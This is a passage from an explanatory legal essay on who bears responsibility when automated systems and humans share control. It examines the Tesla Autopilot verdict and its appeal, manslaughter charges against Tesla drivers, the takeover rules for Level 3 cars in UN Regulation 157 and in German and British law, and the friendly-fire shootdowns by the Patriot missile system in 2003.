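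*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiffs must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under either test, the jury must consider what was technically possible when the company made the product, in this case 2019.

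The plaintiffs said the car lacked three features. The table gives the replies that Tesla (2025) made in a motion after the trial.

| Missing feature | The plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which uses maps to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Tesla's own manual warned against using Autosteer on roads like this one | Only one car had it in 2019, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving; McGee knew the road and would have crashed anyway |
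| A camera that checks where the driver is looking | Sensing hands on the wheel did not keep McGee's attention on the road | Only four cars used cameras for this in 2019, and a camera would not have stopped him reaching for his phone |
| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | The car had detected the Tahoe and the end of the road | No car in 2019 could have stopped in these conditions, and braking for such objects would cause false alarms |

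Tesla added that the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which software gathers data for future features but cannot steer or brake. This weakens the inference that the car could have responded to the danger it detected but did not. The point about false alarms is also serious, for the same reasons as at Uber. But emergency braking that ignores anything outside the lane is of little use where the road, and therefore the lane, ends.

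Tesla's reply on driver monitoring is less convincing. Tesla argues that McGee signaled to the system that he was in control by keeping his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. But for part of that time he was looking for a phone on the floor. If the system classified him as attentive while he did so, that supports the plaintiffs' complaint about the monitoring.

The warning claim looks weaker than the design claim. The plaintiffs relied on Tesla's marketing, including a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and on optimistic predictions by its chief executive, Elon Musk. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car. About a minute before the crash, he had also received a message that the cruise control would not brake. Tesla and the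 Chamber argue that nobody needs a warning that driving without looking is dangerous. That seems right, but McGee's mistake may have been to believe that the car would protect him while he looked away briefly, and the name Autopilot did not correct that belief.

### How the percentages became sums

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. It awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. In millions of dollars, the calculation was

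total compensation = 59 + 70 = 129

Tesla's share = 33% × 129 ≈ 42.6

Tesla's total bill = 42.6 + 200 = 242.6

The jury imposed the extra $200 million on Tesla alone as punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating anyone. The other $86 million or so of compensation was McGee's share. In Florida, unlike England, a defendant generally pays only for its own percentage of the fault. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

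Most of the money at stake in the appeal is punitive damages. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to cap these at three times compensatory damages, but disagreed about which figure to multiply. Tesla meant its own share of the compensatory damages, which would make its total bill, including that share, about $172 million in the rounded figures of Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The plaintiffs meant the full $129 million, which would set the cap at $387 million and allow the whole $200 million punitive award. Tesla also argues that Florida statute limits punitive damages to three times its share, and that the US Constitution limits them to no more than the share itself. The table shows how much money depends on these arguments.

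| Outcome | Compensation ($m) | Punitive damages ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages are capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages are capped at Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| Total compensation falls to $69m, as Tesla proposes, with no punitive damages | 22.8 | 0 | 22.8 |
| Tesla wins on liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

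Tesla's main argument against any punitive award is that Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Earlier in 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against the company on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical. This argument seems stronger on appeal than Tesla's claim that it bears no responsibility at all, because a company can design a product badly without showing that degree of disregard for life.

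The jury also heard about Tesla's handling of the car's crash data, which it had failed to give the plaintiffs when they asked for it. Tesla said this was a mistake and later argued that the evidence had prejudiced the jury. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom penalised the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the data.

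In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that excessive awards deter useful innovation. They asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they asked it to strike out the punitive damages or at least cut them to three times Tesla's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

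### Whether the power to override makes the driver solely responsible

Tesla maintains that McGee was the only cause of the crash. He could take control at any time, he was already overriding the cruise control with his foot, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs accepted that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

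But a crash can have more than one cause, and Tesla had an earlier chance to prevent this one. It had recorded 23 strikeouts in three months without significantly restricting McGee's use of Autopilot. If McGee's power to override the car excused Tesla from restricting his use, that power would work much like the old last-clear-chance rule.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot steered well enough for drivers to stop watching the road, and that Tesla's checks let them. On that view, McGee's inattention resulted partly from the design, so Tesla can't treat it as unforeseeable misuse. NHTSA similarly wrote in 2022 that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable. Tesla objects that NHTSA criticized its driver monitoring only five years after the crash. However, the NTSB had already raised the problem. After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot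 crash, it recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. Tesla did not respond to the NTSB's report, and says NHTSA ultimately rejected the recommendations.

It is harder to prove that the design caused this particular crash. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and drivers without Autopilot had run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have put his phone away if Autopilot had been unavailable, and she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. Her most useful evidence was that the changes Tesla made in the 2023 recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from Autopilot on the day of the crash. Many people would not feel around on the floor for a phone while steering for themselves, so it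 is plausible that McGee would not have done so without Autosteer, but this is still a guess about one man's behaviour.

Tesla's best answer to the claim that the car should have braked is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, since few drivers would want a car to override the pedal. This is a poor answer to the claim about strikeouts, because with a longer lockout he would have been driving an ordinary car and known it, whether or not he was pressing the accelerator.

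Tesla and its supporters warn that companies will leave out safety features if a jury can punish them for not adding more. This concern is serious for braking outside the lane, which Tesla says no manufacturer offered in 2019. It is much weaker for a longer lockout, because Tesla already had the data and only needed to change a rule in its software. The difference could matter on appeal, because Tesla argues that it is entitled to a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury lacked enough evidence.

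Who the victim was probably made a difference too. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the claim in that trial concerned a driver who had been drinking. Unlike a driver who accepts a message on the touchscreen, Benavides Leon and Angulo had not taken on any role. A jury that sympathised with them could still assign most of the fault to McGee.

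### Two drivers charged with manslaughter

A criminal court decides whether the accused committed the crime, and it does not divide fault into percentages. A flaw in the car helps the accused only if it raises doubt about his own conduct or about what caused the death.

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in December 2019 when his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. California prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. At a preliminary hearing they presented evidence that his car had detected a hand on the wheel and that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. He pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. As in Vasquez's case,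 there was no trial, so no jury decided how much attention the law requires of someone using driver assistance.

Michael Butler's case is different because he seems to have overridden the system. On 19 June 2026, his Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, continued straight through the junction and crashed into a house. Martha Avila, 76, died. Butler had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

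Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter. According to the arrest affidavit, as described in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he told police that he was delivering food, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". He denied having felt ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs. The affidavit also put his speed at 73 mph and alleged that he had not braked in the last minute. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on social media that the driver kept pressing the accelerator even after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

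| | Riad | Butler |
|---|---|---|
| System in use | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| What the driver reportedly did | Failed to brake | Pressed the accelerator fully |
| What a court has established | Guilt of vehicular manslaughter, by a no-contest plea | Nothing when the NTSB reported in July 2026 |
| What remained open | How a jury would have judged his inattention | Why he pressed the pedal, and the NTSB's probable cause |

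If the data are right, Butler's foot caused the speed that made the crash so destructive, so he did more than fail to cancel the car's action. The data show only that somebody pressed the pedal, though Fortune (2026) reported the finding as a sign that Tesla's software was not to blame. Texas prosecutors still have to prove recklessness. If Butler chose to accelerate on a residential street, the automation has little to do with his guilt. If he lost consciousness and his foot slumped onto the pedal, he made no such choice, and prosecutors would need to find fault in something he did earlier, as they did with Decina. They might show, for example, that Butler had felt himself falling asleep and kept driving.

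A civil claim against Tesla could raise the separate design question of whether a car that is steering itself should still accelerate when the driver fully presses the pedal on a 30 mph street that ends at a house. Tesla could reply that drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard to escape danger, and that overriding the pedal would take away the control that makes them responsible.

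## Road laws that say when responsibility passes back to the driver

Vasquez and McGee both had to watch the road while their cars drove, so after each crash lawyers had to reconstruct what the driver could have seen and when. Some legislators have tried to settle part of that question in advance. Their rules let the driver stop watching the road, require the car to alert her when she needs to take over, and set out what she must do after the alert. Engineers call this Level 3 automation, one step above Tesla's products on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale. The car drives itself only in limited conditions, and someone must be in the driving seat to take over.

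### Ten seconds before the car stops itself

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main technical standard for these cars. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without help from the driver. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). Drivers can use the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The speed limit rose from 60 to 130 km/h in January 2023, but a car that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

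When the car can no longer continue, it makes a transition demand, which works as follows:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. It turns off any film or game on its built-in screens, and keeps driving.
2. Within four seconds it strengthens the alert, which must now include a vibration or something else the driver can feel.
3. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the car checks that she is attentive, for example that she is looking mainly at the road, before it hands over. She can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.
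4. If she does not respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and begins a safe stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². It may not begin this stop until at least ten seconds after the demand started, unless the car or the system has a severe fault.

Ten seconds is therefore the minimum, and a manufacturer can give the driver longer. For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to finish its safe stop before reaching it. The table applies the ten-second minimum to two speeds, assuming the car does not slow down.

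| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance needed | about 200 m | about 525 m |
| Distance at which a stationary obstacle becomes an emergency | 28 m | 130 m |

At 130 km/h the car has to ask about 19 seconds before it reaches the exit.

The car can't always give that much notice. When it meets something unexpected, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen off a lorry, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem. If it can avoid a collision only by braking at 5 m/s² or more, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself, braking as hard as necessary, swerving, or both. The last row of the table comes from this threshold. At 130 km/h, the emergency begins when a stationary obstacle is 3.6 seconds away, which is too little time for many drivers who have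 been reading to take over.

Uber's design did the opposite, holding back the brakes in an emergency and relying on Vasquez to act. The regulation also allows the car to delay handing over control until the danger has passed, and to weaken or ignore driver input that would cause an imminent collision, such as pressing the accelerator when a house is just ahead.

The driver has to stay available, and the car has to check that she is by detecting at least two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it doesn't detect them, it warns her, and if she does nothing for 15 seconds, it makes a transition demand. She can read or watch a film, but she can't sleep for long or move to the back seat.

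The regulation governs only how manufacturers build the car, so whether a driver who misses the demand has broken the law depends on each country's rules for drivers.

### Germany: free to look away, but ready to return

Until 2017, a German driver who relied completely on such a system would have broken her general duty of care. Germany then amended its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Anyone who switches the system on and uses it still counts as the driver, even though the car is steering. But section 1b allows her to turn away from the traffic and the controls, provided that she stays alert enough to take over at any time. She has to do so without delay in two situations:

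- The system asks her to.
- She recognises, or obvious circumstances mean she ought to recognise, that the conditions for using the system properly no longer exist.

A paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, explains "without delay" as "without culpable delay", so the driver does not have to act instantly. It adds that courts have to judge each case individually. The Act also requires the car to ask early enough, but does not say how many seconds that means. The consumer federation vzbv (2017), in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen*, had criticised the draft for not defining a timely request or proper use. Germany's rule thus sets when the driver's duty begins, but leaves a court to decide how quickly she should have acted.

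The rules on compensation are firmer. If a vehicle in operation kills or injures someone, the person or company that runs it for their own purposes (the "keeper", usually the owner) has to pay even if they did nothing wrong. Only force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural disaster, excuses the keeper. The driver is also liable unless they show that the harm was not their fault. The Act caps these claims at €5 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property, and doubles both caps when the automated system caused the damage. Victims can still claim more where other laws allow it.

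The presumption against the driver applies only to compensation, and prosecutors still have to prove her guilt. To avoid paying compensation, she has to show that she wasn't careless, whereas the warehouse supervisor's victim had to prove that the supervisor was. The driver's best evidence may be the car's record of when it signalled her to take over and what she did. Under Regulation 157, the system can't switch on unless its recorder is working.

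The keeper is not strictly liable to anyone who was helping to operate the vehicle, so a driver injured by her own car has to seek compensation from someone else, such as the manufacturer. Her passenger can still claim from the keeper.

### The supervisor who is not in the car

In 2021 Germany added rules for vehicles with no driver. According to the Library of Congress (2021), they cover vehicles that can drive themselves within a defined operating area. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve certain manoeuvres.

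The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. Suppose a driverless shuttle finds a fallen tree across its lane and can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle must stop in the safest place possible, suggest a way around the tree and send her enough information to judge the suggestion. This is an approval design, so the shuttle moves only if she approves. If she does not respond, the passengers wait in the stopped shuttle.

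She can also cancel the vehicle's actions by deactivating it at any time, and it then brings itself to a safe stop. The Act requires her to deactivate it only when the vehicle signals that she should, and she must then do so without delay. The vehicle must give that signal with sufficient time to spare. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop on its own. It must also refuse any manoeuvre she orders that would endanger anybody.

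These rules avoid much of what went wrong in Tempe. No one has to watch an uneventful road for hours, and the vehicle does not depend on a person to intervene at the last second. The presumption of fault applies to drivers, and the Act does not treat the technical supervisor as a driver, so an injured person who sues her would probably have to prove that she was careless. A claim against the keeper is simpler because the keeper is strictly liable. The keeper must also make sure that somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks.

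Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, object that the law gives keepers many duties that private owners could hardly meet. A bus company can employ supervisors and arrange the regular maintenance that the law requires, but a family with one car realistically can't. The objection is less serious for robotaxis because companies run them in fleets. German law already allows robotaxis in principle, as Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*.

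### Britain: immunity until the time runs out

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes closer to a fixed rule. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, such as running a red light or dangerous driving. A car qualifies only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. Drivers who must watch the road, such as those using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), therefore get no immunity.

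The idea came from a joint report published in January 2022 by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The commissions thought it unrealistic to let someone stop paying attention and then expect her to notice a burst tyre or a road-closure sign. Under their scheme, she only has to respond to a transition demand. They also wanted to shift from punishing individuals to regulating the company behind the system, which can correct a fault in every car it has sold.

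The Act doesn't specify how many seconds the transition period lasts, but ministers must make rules designed to ensure that the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including if she has a disability, and has time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, alert her again when the period ends, and deal safely with the situation if she still hasn't responded.

Her immunity normally ends with the transition period. The law firm Shoosmiths writes in *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* that she is liable from then on for driving offences and for accidents that the vehicle causes. But the Act preserves her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive user. Even without immunity, she is guilty only if prosecutors prove an offence, and under the Act the car's behaviour does not count as hers when she did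 not bring it about.

There are other exceptions. The immunity does not cover:

- her own condition or qualifications, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk or having no licence
- unpaid tolls
- a badly parked car, if she chooses to leave it there
- use outside the authorised places and conditions, if she tampered with the car to make this possible or knew that someone else had.

The Act also deals with one kind of prior fault, much as the court did in *Decina*. It is an offence to use a car in self-driving mode if its dangerous state would have been obvious to a careful user when the system was switched on. If that state causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

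A user-in-charge who relies on the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not run out. If she argues instead that the car did not handle her failure to respond, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This division is sensible because she can't be expected to prove how the software failed.

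While the immunity lasts, the company that obtained the car's authorisation, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can fine the company, order it to change the system or compensate road users, or suspend the authorisation. These are regulatory sanctions, so the company is not convicted of dangerous driving. For vehicles with nobody in charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. A British operator can be a company, whereas Germany assigns a comparable task to a named individual.

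A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to show that the user-in-charge missed a demand or that the software was defective.

### One crash under both laws

Suppose a woman borrows her brother's car and reads a novel while it drives her along a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. Heavy snow begins to cover the lane markings, and the car issues a transition demand with a ten-second transition period. She keeps reading. The car then hits a broken-down van and injures the van's driver. Assume that both laws are fully in force and that she had no obvious reason to take over before the demand.

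| Time from demand to crash | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | She is probably not at fault | Immune |
| 8 seconds | Depends on why she had not taken over | Immune |
| 15 seconds | She is probably at fault | Immunity has ended, unless the car failed to deal safely with her silence |

Her brother has to compensate the van driver in every German version because he is the keeper, and the insurer pays in every British version, so the versions differ in how they affect her.

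If the car hits the van two seconds after demanding that she take over, it was 60 metres away when it made the demand. Braking from the car's speed at 7 m/s² takes about 64 metres, so she could not have stopped in time even if she had responded instantly. In Germany, that should allow her to show that the crash was not her fault. In Britain, she doesn't need the calculation, because the transition period has not ended. Under both laws, a driver who is warned too late is not to blame, and the victim is still paid.

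The laws differ most in the eight-second case. To stop before hitting the van, she would have had to start braking within about 5.9 seconds of the demand. The takeover experiments described earlier suggest that some conscientious people would miss that deadline. A German court might accept that she was still working out what was around her. It would be less sympathetic if she had delayed to finish her chapter, but she could still argue that a prompt driver would also have crashed. In Britain she cannot be prosecuted for how the car drove, even if she heard the demand and ignored it.

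**After fifteen seconds**, the car would have slowed to 36 km/h if it began its safe stop after ten. In Germany, she has no good explanation unless she had suddenly fallen ill. In Britain, she has lost her normal immunity, but if the car hits a stationary van during its safe stop, it has arguably not dealt safely with her failure to respond, which would make her immune after all.

Her position is worse if the car works as it should. For example, the car might stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, and a motorcyclist might hit it from behind. If the stop met the authorisation rules, she can't blame the car, and prosecutors could argue that a careful driver would have taken over and driven on. The end of the transition period matters most in cases like this.

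The British rule can also give someone who tries to prevent a crash weaker protection than someone who does nothing. If she grabs the wheel after seven seconds, she is no longer the user-in-charge. If she then swerves into a car in the next lane, she is protected only if the crash results from something the car did earlier and her own driving was as good as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. Those circumstances include being handed a car that is heading for a van, so a court should make allowances, much as it would under the sudden-emergency rule. Even so, legal advice about what to do in the first ten seconds might differ from road-safety advice.

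### Whether the rules ask too much of drivers

Critics have long said that ten seconds is too short, and Britain's transport department has raised the same concern. The experiments give them some support, since most distracted drivers had taken over by then but some had not yet checked their mirrors. The usual reply is that the driver doesn't have to be in full command after ten seconds, because the car keeps driving until she takes over and stops if she doesn't. This is a good answer for a slow driver, but less so for one who responds after six seconds and takes control before she understands the traffic. Regulation 157 requires the car to check where she is looking, but a camera can't detect whether she has noticed a motorcycle behind her.

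The safe stop is also risky, because heavy traffic alongside may leave the car nowhere safer to stop than its own lane. A longer transition period would reduce the number of these stops, but the car would have to alert the driver earlier, which would cause more false alarms.

Germany's Act requires a driver to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The other main objection is that this seems to require her to watch for problems, which would make the permission to look away worth little. But the duty does not cover every hazard on the road. The system should handle a van stopped ahead in clear weather, for example. The Act also expressly allows her to turn away, so it would be odd to call something obvious if she could discover it only by watching the road. Thick smoke or a burst tyre would be obvious to a driver reading a novel,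 unlike a faded lane marking.

Much then depends on what counts as proper use, which the manufacturer describes in the car's documentation. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports a concern that manufacturers could fill the description with disclaimers to limit their own liability. If the description excluded heavy rain, tunnels and low sun, the driver would have to notice all three. The Act offers some protection by requiring the car to alert the driver to any use that conflicts with the description. Pinsent Masons notes that this feature may be hard to build. It adds that a car without it strictly falls outside the law, so the driver would not be allowed to use the system at all.

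The British approach avoids these arguments because an obvious hazard never passes responsibility back to the driver. As a result, a user-in-charge who looks up, sees a child on the road and goes back to her film may commit no driving offence. The Law Commissions accepted that risk in exchange for certainty. This seems reasonable if the cars are as safe as the Act requires, since very few people would behave like that and most would brake whatever the law said.

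### The rules and the cars in 2026

Hardly anyone can rely on these rules yet. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024, but its immunity provisions did not take effect then, and an official copy from that August still marks them as not yet in force. The government can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 ministers said they intended to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable no driver in Britain has the immunity in December 2026.

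German drivers have been able to use Level 3 for longer, but only in a few models. Mercedes-Benz won approval in 2021 for Drive Pilot, which at first worked only in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. BMW began offering a similar system in its 7 Series in 2024. Both were options on expensive cars. In January 2026 Mercedes said it would leave Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class for the time being, and it has put more effort into systems that the driver has to watch. German courts have therefore had little opportunity to decide how many seconds "without delay" allows.

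Newer UN rules cover systems below and above Level 3. One regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets minimum safety requirements for driver control assistance systems, which it treats as Level 2, the same level as Tesla's. Autohaus reports in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* that UN members have also agreed on approval rules requiring fully autonomous cars to be at least as safe as a human driver.

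Germany plans to bring back the human supervisor for some commercial services. In December 2026 the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, presented proposals for "accompanied" operation, which Knauth (2026) describes in *Verkehr*. Companies could carry paying passengers in vehicles that do not yet meet every requirement for driverless operation, as long as someone sits behind the wheel to take over in danger. That person would have much the same job as Vasquez. The final law will need to specify whether the supervisor must watch the road or may wait for an alert from the vehicle.

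## Air-defence missiles that fire unless the crew stops them

Britain and Germany can let drivers look away because the car can stop if nobody takes over. An air-defence crew has no such fallback, because an incoming missile keeps coming while they think. Some air-defence systems therefore fire by themselves unless the crew stops them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In the first case, the crew seems to have chosen to fire, and in the second, an officer gave an order without realising what it would do, so neither seems to be a case of a crew failing to stop an automatic weapon.

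### Why the crew may have only seconds

Suppose, using invented figures, that a radar detects a ballistic missile 60 seconds before impact. The battery has to launch its interceptor at least 30 seconds before impact, and the software needs 10 seconds to classify the target. The crew then has 20 seconds to decide, which may be enough for one missile. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has an average of two seconds for each.

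If the crew must approve each shot, the battery won't fire at any incoming missile the crew doesn't get to in time. A battery that fires unless the crew cancels will fire at all ten, and the crew can spend its 20 seconds looking for mistakes. The cancel design makes sense when almost everything on the radar is hostile, but it is much more dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying.

### Patriot's two modes

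Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot system as a US Army engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot tracks and classifies targets but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which puts this mode at level 6 on the ladder of automation. The crew can also abort a missile for a short time after launch.

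The crew works from a radar display, on which a symbol shows how the software has classified each target. They can question that classification and send an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. But Hawley complains that the automatic mode has few points at which operators can influence a decision before the system fires.

The Army adapted this automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where targets are much easier to misidentify, and the Army originally advised against using the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley thinks the war left the Army too confident in the mode.

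### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were returning to their base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit their Tornado and killed them. According to the RAF Board of Inquiry findings summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the Patriot crew. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, got no reply, and launched.

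The Board found a long chain of causes:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
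- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The summary uses "autonomously" to mean that the battery lacked its usual links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself. It does not name the mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. A senior British defence source also blamed "human intervention", according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). This suggests an approval design, in which the aircraft would probably have survived if the crew had done nothing. Some doubt remains because Hawley blames both shootings on the Army's reliance on the automatic mode.

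This crew had a minute, far longer than Vasquez had in Tempe, but little chance of discovering the mistake. Every check available to them indicated a missile, and they followed the rules for firing in self-defence. The Ministry's summary reports no charges or disciplinary action against them.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. While the launchers were on standby, a battery would not fire if its crew did nothing, even in automatic mode.

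| Patriot's setting | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The battery fires |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | No launch until someone makes a launcher ready |

On 2 April 2003, two batteries near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the two reports made everyone more confident, but if the same fault caused both, neither did much to confirm the other.

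The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, found an F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch itself. But *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, another news report on the inquiry, says the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account better.

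The officer apparently didn't notice that the order had changed the system from one that needed the crew's approval to fire into one that would fire unless the crew cancelled. Only a cancellation could now save White, and neither Hawley nor The Washington Post says how many seconds remained.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The criticism also seems to focus on the wrong moment. To abort the interceptor, the officer would have had to realise during its flight that the order had caused a launch and that the target was not a missile. Not knowing which mode the batteries were in was a clearer mistake, though the Army shares the blame if its training did not make the effect of "ready" obvious.

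In December 2004, US Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Army may have dropped the recommended reprimand, or Central Command may not have counted it as discipline. White's father told The Washington Post he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the two shootings are added to the nine engagements,

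share of sorties that Patriot shot down = 2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005%

share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft = 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%

This is the false-alarm problem again. Patriot left almost every friendly aircraft alone, yet nearly one in five of its engagements hit one.

The panel blamed poor IFF, poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, and a "largely automatic" way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful that this will help, because people are bad at monitoring automation. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He says the Army added similar incidents to its training after 2003 but did not make the training much longer.

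Requiring approval is also risky. After White's death, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this left them effectively unable to fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Who answers under the law of war

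The law of war crimes mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, so killing allied airmen by mistake is normally a matter for military discipline or a country's own criminal law. A battery in automatic mode could instead shoot down an airliner carrying civilians.

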